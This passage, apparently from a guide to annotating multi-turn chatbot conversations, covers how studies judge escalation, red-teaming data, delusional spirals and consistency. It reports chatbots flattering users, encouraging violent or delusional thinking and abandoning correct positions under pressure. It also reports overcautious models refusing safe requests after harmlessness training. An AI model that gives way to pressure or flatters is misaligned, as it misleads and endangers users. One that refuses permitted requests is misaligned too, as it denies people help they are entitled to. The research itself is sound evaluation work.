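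Projects can also direct annotators to tasks that models still do poorly. Gupta and Siegel report that editing earlier versions was the weakest area, with a best score of 57.5% in March 2026. If the runner asks to go back to "the plan before you added cycling", the annotator has to scroll up to find that plan and compare it with each candidate. Few people will do this without being told to, so the interface could show the earlier plan next to the candidates.

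## Judging escalation over several turns

Escalation is a rise over several turns in the risk or harmfulness of what a user asks or an assistant answers. Over five turns, the runner goes from asking for a training plan to asking how many painkillers would let her run despite her doctor's ban. No message is a big step from the one before, so annotators who compare each turn only with the previous one can easily miss the escalation.

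### Riskier requests, riskier answers, or a risky sum

Annotators often have to tell apart three patterns that can look alike in a transcript:

- **The user's requests grow riskier.** The runner moves from week two of the plan to painkillers. If the assistant handles each request well, it has done nothing wrong, however alarming the conversation becomes.
- **The assistant's answers grow riskier.** It advises against running in turn 3, allows a jog in turn 4 and recommends a dose in turn 5. This can happen even when a user just repeats the same request.
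- **Each answer is acceptable, but the sum is not.** The assistant mentions that some people return to jogging early, and a turn later it gives the maximum dose on the packet. Either answer might be fine alone. Together they give her a reason to run and a way to ignore the pain.

A form with one box for "risk" mixes up the first two patterns, so the request and the answer should have separate labels. *ETHICMIND* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot system that automatically puts the user's situation into one of six categories at each turn, from harmless conversation to serious illegal conduct, before planning its answer. An annotation form could ask people for the same category. But separate labels for each turn still don't reveal the third pattern, which requires judging several answers together.

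### Five ways to record escalation

Suppose the runner's conversation went in two ways. In the first version, the assistant makes one serious mistake and corrects it. In the second, it never says anything very bad but gradually stops protecting her. The numbers are invented severity scores, where 0 means no concern, 1 slight concern, 2 serious concern and 3 danger.

| Turn | Request | One mistake, then a correction | Gradual slide |
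|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 10 km plan (0) | An ordinary plan (0) | An ordinary plan (0) |
| 2 | News of the doctor's ban (0) | Sympathy, and advice to rest (0) | Sympathy, and advice to rest (0) |
| 3 | Week two (1) | Gentle exercise to check with the doctor (0) | Brisk walking, with no mention of the doctor (1) |
| 4 | Surely a short jog is fine? (2) | A slow 2 km can't hurt (3) | Some people start jogging again earlier than planned (1) |
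| 5 | How many painkillers would let me run? (3) | Takes back the advice to jog, gives no dose for running, and tells her to call the doctor (0) | The maximum daily dose on the packet, with no comment on running (1) |

The requests escalate in the same way in both versions. The five methods give different verdicts on the answers.

| Method | One mistake, then a correction | Gradual slide |
|---|---|---|
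| Choice at each turn | Each answer beat an alternative | Each answer beat an alternative |
| Severity score at each turn | 0, 0, 0, 3, 0 (average 0.6) | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 (average 0.6) |
| First turn that scores 2 or more | Turn 4 | None |
| Worst turn | 3 | 1 |
| Judgement of the whole | Probably acceptable, if she hasn't already gone running | Probably harmful |

The choices alone don't measure severity, because the rejected answer in turn 5 may have been much worse than the chosen one or nearly as good. The averages are equal, although the conversations went wrong in different ways. The first version fails under the first-crossing and worst-turn methods and the second passes, but a reader who judges the whole conversation may reach the opposite result. Only that reader is likely to treat the dose in the second version as a serious problem, because its seriousness depends on what the assistant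 said about jogging just before.

Scoring every turn takes the most work, but it also preserves the most information, since researchers can find the worst turn and the first crossing from the scores. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, participants labelled changes in their mood, answered yes-or-no questions, wrote an ideal answer and compared three candidates at every turn. Only 38 of the 200 conversations went beyond six turns, which *AttuneBench* attributes to the workload. Short conversations are a particular problem for studying escalation, which may take more than six turns to develop.

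When scoring every turn is too much work, asking annotators two questions at the end of the conversation would cover most of what matters. The first is "In which turn, if any, did the assistant first go too far?", which gives developers a place to start looking for the cause. The second is "Did the conversation as a whole make the user more likely to come to harm?", which can catch gradual escalation.

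### How the 2022 red-teaming study recorded harm

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its red-teaming data. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 red-teaming attempts. They wrote a short description of their plan before each conversation and didn't know which of several models they were talking to.

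The researchers asked crowdworkers for four turns, but the interface did not enforce this, and most conversations had between one and four. At each turn, crowdworkers chose the more harmful of two answers. The researchers used this design to double the chances of finding a failure and to collect comparisons for training a reward model. They left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective. At the end of the conversation, crowdworkers rated from 0 to 4 how well they had succeeded in making the assistant say something bad.

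The study therefore had a human choice at each turn and a human rating of the whole conversation, but no human severity score for each answer. The researchers used a reward model trained on the choices to score each answer, taking into account the conversation before it. More harmful answers got lower scores, and the researchers used the lowest score to summarise the conversation. They report that using the average instead made little difference to their results.

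The lowest score is a reasonable summary if one dangerous answer is enough to cause harm, but it discards the order of events. In one of the paper's examples, the model engages with a harmful request at first and becomes more reluctant as the requests get worse. A conversation in which the model was reluctant at first and became more willing could have the same lowest score.

The crowdworkers' ratings were only loosely related to the lowest scores. Ganguli and colleagues also had three reviewers rate the success of attempts from a sample of 1,000 conversations. Agreement among the reviewers and the original crowdworker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five grades to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original crowdworker.

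Part of the disagreement probably comes from the missing definition. Lack of expertise may also contribute, since the researchers doubted that crowdworkers could always tell whether dangerous-sounding technical instructions would work. In turn 5 of the runner's conversation, an annotator who knows nothing about painkillers might rate a safe dose as harmful or miss a dangerous one.

### What choosing the worse answer did to training

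Earlier in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, a model might recommend therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained the models too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues blame this partly on how they collected the data. A model can score very well on harmlessness by saying "I can't answer that", which only requires it to recognise a risky request. It is harder to explain why a request is dangerous and persuade the user to do something else. The researchers call a model that can do this a "hostage negotiator".

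Their data contained few examples of such answers after the first turn. Each conversation continued from the more harmful answer, so the next two candidates followed a bad one. The rejected candidate was less harmful but not necessarily good. A model trained on these comparisons could therefore learn what to avoid in a long conversation without learning what a skilled answer looks like. In the runner's case, it might learn not to recommend a dose but never be trained on an answer that explains why hiding the pain is risky and helps her plan the next six weeks.

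The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training. They also planned to have crowdworkers choose the best answer in future red-teaming, and advised others to continue conversations mainly from the better answers. But this can also be confusing, and some crowdworkers in early trials made mistakes when they had to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the least harmful answer. An interface could reduce the confusion by having one person write the messages and another judge the answers.

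This explanation came after the fact. Bai and colleagues did not train two otherwise identical models on data collected under the two rules, so it is unclear how much of the excessive caution came from choosing the worse answer. Some of it could have arisen under either rule because refusing is easy to learn.

### Why "less harmful" doesn't mean "acceptable"

A choice between two answers only ranks them. If two answers to the painkiller question score 3 and 2 for severity, the second is less harmful, but nobody should give it to the runner. If the scores are 1 and 0, the less harmful answer is fine. The dataset records both cases the same way, as one preferred and one rejected answer.

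Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, checked how often this matters in Anthropic's data. They hand-labelled a random 10% (about 4,200) of the 42,000 conversations whose final answer counted as the more harmless choice.

| Label | What the assistant did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refused for safety reasons, or explained the harm and gave advice | 11.8% |
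| Unhelpful | Failed to understand, repeated the question, asked for more information or wrote nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answered the harmful request or expressed harmful opinions about minority groups | 43.7% |

In the harmful cases, the crowdworkers had what the researchers call an "illusion of choice", because the chosen answer counts as harmless in the data even when it was only better than the alternative. In the unhelpful cases, choosing nonsense over a harmful answer is sensible, but a model trained on many such choices may learn to be safe by failing to understand.

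The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers labelled the conversations themselves, with only one person judging each. The labels also apply to whole conversations, so a harmful answer from an earlier turn may sometimes have counted against a better final answer. Even if the true share of acceptable conversations were three times as high, most of the "harmless" examples would still not show how an assistant should behave.

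Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small, older models that had not had extensive safety training. They trained one version of each on Anthropic's helpfulness data alone and another on the full dataset. For GPT-2 Large, adding the red-teaming data raised refusals of unsafe requests from 0.1% to 61%, but also refusals of safe requests from 0.1% to 34%. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its answers, up from 0.1%. The refusal figures come from a search for set phrases, so they may include answers in which the model had failed to understand the request.

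These results fit the worry that models learn to fail safely, but choosing the worse answer isn't the only possible cause. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-teaming part of the data, so a model may learn to refuse any request that contains them. When the researchers removed conversations that mentioned identity groups, GPT-2 Large refused fewer safe requests (23%), but also fewer unsafe ones (49%). Another model, Pythia, refused slightly more safe requests than before.

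A separate label for acceptability, like the one in Meta's safety data for Llama 2, would let researchers learn from a choice between two bad answers without treating the preferred answer as an example of good behaviour.

### Judging one rule at a time

In the rule-breaking task of DeepMind's Sparrow project, Glaese and colleagues had each participant judge whether the chatbot had broken one written rule. Participants didn't have to interpret the undefined word "harmful" or compare answers, so they could record a violation even if every possible answer was bad.

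The researchers used these judgements to train a model that estimates the probability that Sparrow broke a given rule at any point in a conversation. The judgements resemble the worst-turn method with only two grades. They don't record which turn contained the violation or whether the answers were getting worse. One extra click on the first offending answer would identify the turn.

Sparrow's final version broke the rule in 8% of these conversations. When the researchers trained the model on general preferences without the rule judgements, people chose its answers much more often, but it broke more rules. People's choices of the best answer evidently don't provide enough information about rule-breaking, at least when many of those people have never seen the rules.

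Rules are clearer than the word "harmful", although Glaese and colleagues report that participants still disagreed about some violations. Rules fit some kinds of escalation better than others. A rule against medical advice would probably cover the dose in turn 5, but it would be less useful for judging the gradual escalation as a whole, where the danger comes from combining a remark about jogging with a fact about painkillers.

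### Gradual harm in ordinary use

In red-teaming, a person tries to make the chatbot fail. More recent research studies users who want comfort, company or agreement, and whose conversations become harmful without anyone intending it. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, call this "implicit harm". They say repeated emotional reinforcement can slowly increase a user's distress even though no message is openly toxic, so filters that check single messages don't detect the harm.

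The most direct evidence comes from users who report having been harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on the chat logs of 19 such users, which contain 391,562 messages. A team that included a psychiatrist read samples, drew up 53 possible labels and reduced them to 28. Some labels apply only to users, such as expressing suicidal thoughts, and others only to the chatbot, such as claiming to be sentient.

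A language model then labelled all the messages, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on a sample of 560. The model agreed with the researchers nearly as well as they agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.566, compared with Fleiss's kappa of 0.613). It labelled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and more than 80% of the chatbots' messages as showing signs of flattery or excessive agreement. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

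These figures describe 19 people selected because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how common such conversations are. They also don't show whether the user or the chatbot led the other. Romantic messages and claims of sentience were more frequent in longer conversations, but Moore and colleagues note that such messages could be a cause or a result of heavy use.

Labeling users' and chatbots' messages separately makes it possible to study which change first. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) does this with a language model, which marks whether each message endorses a delusion, meaning that its writer seems to believe something impossible or highly implausible. Three human raters agreed moderately on a sample, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.60 for chatbot messages and 0.53 for users' messages.

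In both studies, the labelling model received only the target message and the three messages before it. This is probably enough to recognise a delusion when someone states it openly, but not to judge the combined effect of mild answers.

Some researchers use simulated users to control how a conversation escalates. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) turns 18 documented cases into 2,160 scenarios in which a user's condition worsens through clinical stages, with three to five user messages per stage. Because the researchers decide how the user gets worse, chatbots' answers are easier to compare. But these conversations can't show whether a better answer would have stopped the decline.

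*AI Psychosis* (2026) instead tracks language. Its software scores every turn of a simulated conversation from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to Reddit posts from forums associated with delusions. Because the score measures resemblance rather than endorsement, a chatbot that repeats a user's belief to question it might also score high.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, scored both turns and whole conversations. They had a language model play 30 kinds of vulnerable user, such as someone with psychosis who wants their beliefs confirmed, in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Language models also scored the answers on 13 mental-health risks. Risk increased over the turns on average, and the conversations fell into four groups:

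- low risk throughout
- gradual escalation
- early escalation that persisted
- a rise in risk followed by recovery

A conversation's average turn score correlated at 0.87 with the score for the whole, so either would often be good enough for comparing chatbots. But the average leaves about a quarter of the variation in whole-conversation scores unexplained, and some of that could come from conversations like the runner's, where different problems can produce the same average.

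The rise over turns is harder to interpret because each conversation ended after ten turns or when the simulated user decided that the chatbot had seriously failed. Serious failures therefore tend to come in the last turn, which exaggerates escalation within a conversation, and the chatbot has no chance to recover. But later turns look safer because chatbots that failed early are missing from them. A study of escalation should let at least some conversations continue after the first failure.

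Twenty-seven clinicians also rated the chatbots' behaviour, giving 488 ratings in total. Two clinicians' scores for the same item correlated at only 0.41, while a clinician's score and the model's correlated at 0.49. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the model was at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement. That is fair, but the clinicians' weak agreement with each other also limits how well their ratings can confirm that the model is right. One of the paper's psychiatrists scored a third of the conversations as wholes and agreed more closely with the model, at 0.73 on a different measure. Because only one person did this, we can't tell whether clinicians would agree with each other more about whole conversations.

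### Flagging too much

Labeling a whole conversation harmful because of one flagged answer becomes less reliable as conversations get longer. Suppose an annotator wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, with each error independent of the others. The chance that a harmless conversation gets at least one flag is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% after five turns and 40% after ten. Researchers who compare short and long conversations by this method could find escalation where there is none. Comparing the share of flagged answers at each turn avoids this problem.

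Hindsight can also lead annotators to flag answers that were reasonable at the time. Once an annotator has read the painkiller question, the walking plan in turn 3 may look careless. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of emotional dependence on AI companions, the five annotators labeled transcripts in chronological order. An interface could also hide the later turns until the annotator has scored the earlier ones.

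In the same study, annotators recorded harm only if the conversation gave evidence that the interaction with the AI had caused it or made it worse. If the runner says she is miserable because she is injured, that isn't harm caused by the assistant. The rule probably misses some real harm, since users don't always explain why they feel worse, but without it almost any conversation with an unhappy person could count as a failure.

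Weilnhammer and colleagues also simulated a control group of healthy users with the same aims, and the scoring model rated the chatbots' answers to them as less concerning. This suggests that the model wasn't just reacting to requests for reassurance or support.

Supportive language is easy to mislabel. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, the labelling model often recorded corrections as emotional validation. An answer such as "I know this is frustrating, but please don't jog" both corrects and validates, so an annotator who can choose only one label has to leave one of these out. *From Reliance to Overreliance* lets annotators give a turn several labels and keeps those that a majority chose.

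Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but miss more real cases. Moore and colleagues had their model score how well each label fitted from 0 to 10. They usually accepted scores of 7 or more, but required 9 for labels about harm. Of the messages the model flagged in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, about a quarter of the chatbot's and a third of the users' were false alarms when checked against the majority human judgment. That error rate may be acceptable for studying trends across thousands of messages, but it would be a poor basis for a decision about one user.

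### The strain on annotators

People who label escalation have to read harmful conversations in order and in full, which makes it harder to limit what they see. Each time they choose the worse answer, they are also likely to make the next turn more unpleasant.

Ganguli and colleagues interviewed content-moderation professionals before designing their task. The researchers warned crowdworkers about the material, let them choose subjects within their own tolerance and encouraged breaks. Reviewers, who read conversations written by other people, could preview and skip any conversation. They earned at least $20 an hour and shared a chat channel with the researchers. Most of the people writing the attacks were paid per set of five conversations, although the professionals had advised against quotas because they add stress.

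In a survey using a scale from 0 to 4, reviewers gave an average rating of 0.31 for how upset the work made them and 1.73 for how attentive it made them. Some wrote that they enjoyed it. This is encouraging, but the survey was optional and produced only 49 responses from 15 people. Anyone who found the work distressing could have left or stopped responding.

Protecting annotators can leave gaps in the data. Glaese and colleagues let participants skip any task or rule without penalty and limited how much data they collected on sensitive subjects. As a result, they had less data for some rules, including all five on which Sparrow did not improve. Those five included rules on stereotypes, insults and medical advice. The researchers also offer other explanations for the lack of improvement, such as search results that supported bad medical answers.

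Skipped conversations are probably worse than average, so leaving them out makes a chatbot look safer than it is. Researchers should record them as skipped, not as harmless, and report how many there were. They could also let annotators stop partway through a conversation and keep the scores for the turns already read. If several annotators stop at the same turn, that is some evidence that the conversation became hard to read there.

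## Judging consistency across turns

An assistant is consistent if it keeps to its earlier statements, position and manner unless it has a good reason to change. In turn 4, the runner argues that a short jog must be fine. If the assistant told her in turn 2 not to run until the six weeks were over and now agrees with her, it has given her two pieces of advice that can't both be right. Forgetting something the user said counts as a fault in contextual appropriateness, not consistency.

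### Four kinds of inconsistency

Each kind of inconsistency has a justified counterpart that can look much the same in a transcript.

| Kind | Inconsistent answer in turn 4 | Justified change |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting a stated fact | Says the plan in turn 1 had two runs a week, when it had three | Admits that it miscounted earlier, and gives the right number |
| Dropping a position under pressure | Allows a short jog because she insists | Allows a short jog because her doctor now does |
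| Applying a standard unevenly | Calls the doctor's advice unproven, but accepts a friend's story about jogging with an injury | Trusts a physiotherapist who examined her more than the friend |
| Drifting in tone or persona | Turns from a calm coach into an excited training partner | Becomes more casual because she asked it to |

An assistant that corrects a mistake should say so. If it just gives a new number, the user can't tell which one to believe, even if the new one is right.

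Uneven standards are the hardest inconsistency to spot because no two statements need to conflict. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether chatbots give in to their users, describes a team lead who thinks a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. An assistant applies an uneven standard if it treats the missed deadline as proof of intent but dismisses records suggesting that the colleague was overloaded. To check for this, an annotator can ask whether the assistant would have accepted equally weak evidence for the opposite conclusion.

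### Pressure and good reasons

Pulipaka and colleagues have one rule for resisting pressure and another for responding to evidence. Under the first, if the team lead says "I need you to take my side", the assistant should keep saying that nobody has shown intent. The second rule applies if he produces a verified message in which the colleague admits intent, and the assistant should then change its view.

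The runner's message in turn 4 could take several forms:

- "Come on, a short jog must be fine." She gives no new reason, so the advice should stay the same.
- "My doctor rang and said I can jog for ten minutes." The assistant can't check this, but it couldn't check the ban either. Accepting her word for the ban and demanding proof that it has ended would be an uneven standard.
- "I read a study that says jogging speeds up healing." The study may not exist or may not apply to her injury. The assistant can discuss it, but should still send her back to the doctor.

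An assistant can sympathise with the runner without giving in. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore score how an assistant responds to feelings separately from whether it holds its position. When they told models to prioritise accuracy, Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate for giving in and related faults fell from 64% to 7%. But its failure rate for responding to feelings rose from 5.5% to 42%, mostly because it ignored or distorted what users had shared. An annotator who gives only a single rating for consistency might reward an assistant for holding its position even when it responds badly to feelings.

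### Why a choice between two answers can miss the problem

Suppose candidate A in turn 4 says, "You know your body best, and a slow 2 km can't hurt." Candidate B says that nothing has changed since turn 2 and suggests asking the doctor about swimming. Side by side, A sounds supportive and answers her question directly, while B repeats old advice and disappoints her. An annotator who doesn't look back at turn 2 may well choose A, especially one who is playing the runner and has just asked for that answer.

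Both *Not One Belief* (2026) and *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cite research by Sharma and colleagues that traces models' excessive agreement partly to human preference data. An annotator can contribute to this just by preferring the friendlier answer, without approving of inconsistency.

When both candidate answers abandon the position the chatbot took earlier in the conversation, the annotator can't choose a consistent one. If each candidate independently has a one-in-three chance of doing this, both will do it in an average of one in nine comparisons.

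| What the candidates do | Chance | What the choice can show |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the advice | 44% | Which firm answer the annotator prefers |
| One gives way | 44% | Whether the annotator prefers the firm or the agreeable answer |
| Both give way | 11% | Which agreeable answer the annotator prefers |

A researcher who has only the choices can't tell these three cases apart. If the candidates had the same faults and always gave way together, each would give way 33% of the time, and no comparison would be between a firm answer and an agreeable one.

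An inconsistent answer can also affect how annotators judge the next turn. If the assistant approves a jog in turn 4, a candidate in turn 5 that returns to the doctor's ban contradicts the latest answer. An annotator who checks only that answer could mark the better candidate as inconsistent. Annotators should therefore check each candidate against all the assistant's earlier answers, and label its consistency separately from choosing which candidate they prefer.

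### Labelling a pair of statements

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Mark the earlier statement, in the assistant's own words.
2. Mark the later one.
3. Say whether both can be true: yes, no, or depending on how one reads them.
4. Say what happened between them, such as a bare objection, an emotional appeal, new evidence or a request for a change.
5. Judge whether the change was warranted.

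If the earlier statement is "No running until the six weeks are over", annotators might label some possible answers in turn 4 as follows.

| Later statement | Can both be true? | What happened between them | Warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A slow 2 km can't hurt." | No | She insisted | No |
| "Ten minutes is fine, since your doctor now allows it." | No | She reported new advice from her doctor | Yes |
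| "Gentle movement will do you good." | Depends on whether "movement" includes jogging | She insisted | Unclear |
| "You shouldn't run, but if you do, stay under 2 km." | Yes, but the second half makes running easier | She insisted | Probably not |

Separating the steps lets researchers reuse the labels. A researcher who thinks the assistant should demand proof from the doctor can disagree with step 5 in the second row and still use the other four. By contrast, annotators of Chen and colleagues' InterMT dataset scored each answer's consistency with the earlier conversation from 0 to 3, giving 3 to answers free of contradictions. Taken literally, that scale would lower an assistant's score for correcting itself.

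When checking for uneven standards, annotators instead use step 3 to decide whether one rule could justify both judgements. When checking tone, they decide whether the same assistant could plausibly have written both passages.

Annotators should also mark what an assistant recommends, because its advice can change while its stated position stays the same. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a test of how long models resist a mistaken user, describes an answer that told a traveller not to believe that a whole nationality are thieves, but to act as if they were. The test didn't count this as giving way, because the answer never stated the stereotype as a general truth. However, the answer scored low on holding its position, and a separate label flagged the discriminatory advice.

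Sometimes the assistant drops a position, leaving no later statement to mark. In turn 4, it might talk about running shoes and never mention the ban, so the form needs an option for dropped positions. The form should also separate reversing a position from suspending judgement. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) draws this distinction, although it counts both as failures. "I can't say whether jogging is safe" protects the runner less than the earlier advice did, but more than telling her to go jogging.

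### What research on contradictions found

The practice of marking the earlier statement comes from research on older chatbots. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset called DECODE, for which crowdworkers were given excerpts from conversations between people. They added one or two messages so that the last one contradicted something the same speaker had said, then marked every earlier message involved. They wrote 17,713 such conversations. For the test data, the researchers kept only the 4,121 in which three more people all saw the contradiction.

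A model trained on DECODE distinguished contradictory conversations from others with 93% accuracy, which fell to 81% when it also had to identify exactly which earlier messages the contradiction involved. On conversations between people and chatbots, half of which ended in a contradiction, it was 85% accurate. In one of these conversations, a chatbot called itself a stay-at-home mother and then said it had no children.

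The detector did much worse when contradictions were rare. In the full set of human–chatbot conversations, only 381 of 8,933 messages were contradictory. The detector found 74% of them, but about three quarters of the messages it flagged were false alarms. Contradictions were probably still more common in this set than in ordinary use, because Nie and colleagues had told some crowdworkers to try to make the chatbots contradict themselves.

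The researchers also used the detector to choose among a chatbot's possible answers. With this selection, the detector flagged self-contradictions in 1.1% of one version's answers, while human judges found them in 25.6%, down from 31.8% without the detector. A project that uses a detector to select its candidates therefore needs people to check the results.

People agree less about contradictions that models produce by accident. In *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) had eight models answer follow-up questions, because these tend to provoke contradictions. Three crowdworkers then checked each answer against an earlier statement. The researchers labelled 10,503 answers contradictory, each judged so by at least two crowdworkers, and 17,271 consistent, each judged so by all three. Fleiss's kappa,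 which measures agreement among the crowdworkers, was between 0.41 and 0.47.

When at least one person saw a contradiction, the other two agreed 78.4% of the time for DECODE's human-written messages, but only 30.4% for the models' answers. Sato and colleagues think models write more ambiguously. In one example, a speaker has had a promising interview and then says it went well because "they called me back to set up an interview". Whether this is a contradiction depends on whether there were two interviews.

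Part of the gap arises because contradictions are more common in one set of answers than the other. Suppose each judge recognises 90% of contradictions and wrongly flags 5% of other answers. If every answer contains a contradiction, as in DECODE's written examples, all three judges will flag 73% of the answers that at least one of them flags. If only 30% do, which is closer to the rate in the models' answers, this falls to 55%. Ambiguity probably explains much of the rest, and is why step 3 includes the "depending on how one reads them" option.

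Models also contradict themselves within a single answer. For seven of the eight models, the researchers found this in at least 4 of the 50 contradictory answers they checked. They found it in none of the 200 written by people. This is another reason for annotators to read each answer to the end.

The models in this study continued conversations that people had written, so they mostly contradicted a human speaker's earlier words instead of their own. Several were also much weaker than current chatbots. The kinds of contradiction the study found are probably a better guide for annotators today than how often they occurred.

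### How models respond to repeated disagreement

Newer research concentrates on models that drop their positions. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues, asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the same question changed only 4–11% of answers, while explicit false claims changed 15–34%. Some answers therefore change without any argument, and a study of pressure should subtract those changes. The models and tasks differ between the two experiments, so the lower figures don't measure progress.

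The user's wording also affects whether a model changes its answer. *Not One Belief* separates telling a model it is wrong from naming another answer, and finds that for short factual answers, naming another answer causes almost all of the changes. Annotators should therefore record whether the user proposed an alternative. The runner did, which may make her message harder to resist than a plain "I disagree".

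SYCON Bench, an early multi-turn test, has 500 five-turn conversations. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduces two measures for it: how soon a model first departs from the expected position, and how often it changes position. The second measure helps distinguish a model that departs from the expected position and later returns to it from one that never returns.

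Tang and colleagues pressured chatbots for up to 25 turns. They started with 100 questions containing a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and 100 containing a stereotype. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who never conceded and adapted each objection to the last answer. It also scored every answer from 4 (firmly holds the correct position) to 0 (states the false claim as a general truth), and a conversation ended at the first 0.

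| Model | False assumption: gave way by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotype: gave way by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false assumptions include the 2–8% of questions on which a model never stated the correct position, which shows ignorance rather than inconsistency. Claude Sonnet 5 judged its own answers, so its results may be biased. One person checked 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 88 of them.

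Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so the last column for each question type is more a stress test than a forecast. The turn 5 figures are more relevant to preference annotation, where conversations are usually short. These figures also depend on how the simulated user argues. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave way by turn 5 on 50% of false assumptions when the objections were adaptive and 20% when they were fixed. Annotators who chat naturally with a model may therefore find faults that scripted messages miss.

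The model conceded most often after emotional appeals. Its position score fell after 44% of them, compared with 22% of plain objections. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model was already starting to concede. A runner who says she will be miserable without her jog is still a good test case.

DeepSeek V4 Pro gave way on 91–93% of false assumptions by turn 25 at every temperature setting, so varying the temperature is unlikely to reliably produce one firm candidate and one agreeable one.

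The newest models do better in shorter conversations, but not reliably. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 five-turn scenarios about giving in to users. Failure rates ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On average, models dropped a position under pressure in 33% of scenarios and treated evidence unevenly in 18%. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first answer, so a single-turn comparison would have missed nearly all of them.

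These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because the researchers built each scenario twice and preferred the version that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed. That model was also one of the eight tested, so its 42% is hard to compare with the other models' rates.

### Why holding firm isn't enough

The user in Tang and colleagues' test is always wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. The small model Olmo3-7b-Base gave way on only 8% of stereotypes, largely because it tended to repeat the same answer whatever the user said. The researchers excluded it from their later analyses.

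In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Kaafar and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by having simulated users push models towards both correct and incorrect answers. Some users claim authority, and others cite a source the model can't check. The researchers use signal detection theory, which separates the ability to distinguish two situations from a general tendency to say yes.

A common measure from this theory is *d′* = *z*(share of correct users the model gives way to) − *z*(share of mistaken users it gives way to). The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of 0 means the model gives way to correct and mistaken users equally often. The figures below are invented.

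| Assistant | Gives way when the user is right | Gives way when the user is wrong | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 90% | 60% | 1.0 |
| Stubborn | 50% | 15% | 1.0 |
| Discerning | 90% | 15% | 2.3 |

On a test with only mistaken users, the stubborn and discerning assistants would score equally. The stubborn assistant would also score far above the agreeable one, although those two are equally good at telling a correction from mere pressure.

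Pulipaka and colleagues include scenarios in which the user supplies good evidence, and every model responded to it every time. That is mildly encouraging, but scenarios that every model passes can't show which models are better at this. A preference dataset needs harder examples. In half of them, the runner's claim about her recovery should justify changing the answer, and in the other half it should sound just as confident but give no reason to change. Annotators can then learn to reward the right response rather than whichever one holds firm.

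### Changes of tone

*CONVODRIFT* (Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConvoDrift, a dataset on tone built from 15,727 generated conversations. In each, a user asks for a text such as an email or a tweet, then requests changes until the conversation reaches six turns. One label, "drift", records whether the user asked for a change of tone. Another records whether the answer is more casual than the previous one, more formal, or neither.

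Despite its name, the first label doesn't identify an assistant that drifts by itself. Researchers have to combine the two.

| | Tone changed | Tone stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| User asked for a change | Justified, if it changed in the right direction | The assistant ignored the request |
| User didn't ask | Unprompted drift | Consistent |

An example in the paper shows why the combination is useful. A user asks for a more formal tweet about recovery, then for a shorter and more direct version. The next answer is shorter but goes back to hashtags and a chatty style. The drift label is "false", which is correct by its definition, but the assistant has arguably abandoned the tone the user had just requested.

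Three annotators checked the labels on 175 shared conversations. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.76 for requested changes and 0.78 for the direction of change. It averaged 0.88 across seven ratings of the conversations, including fluency and coherence.

That agreement probably won't carry over fully to natural conversations. ConvoDrift's users ask for changes in tone two or three times per conversation, with requests like "Rewrite with a more casual, approachable tone". In a natural conversation, the assistant may become a little warmer with every answer without being asked, and annotators have to decide when the change is large enough to count. A different tone may also be appropriate when the topic changes, as when the runner moves from a timetable to her disappointment. ConvoDrift covers only formal and casual language, so it can't show whether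 people would agree about an assistant that becomes flirtatious or bossy.

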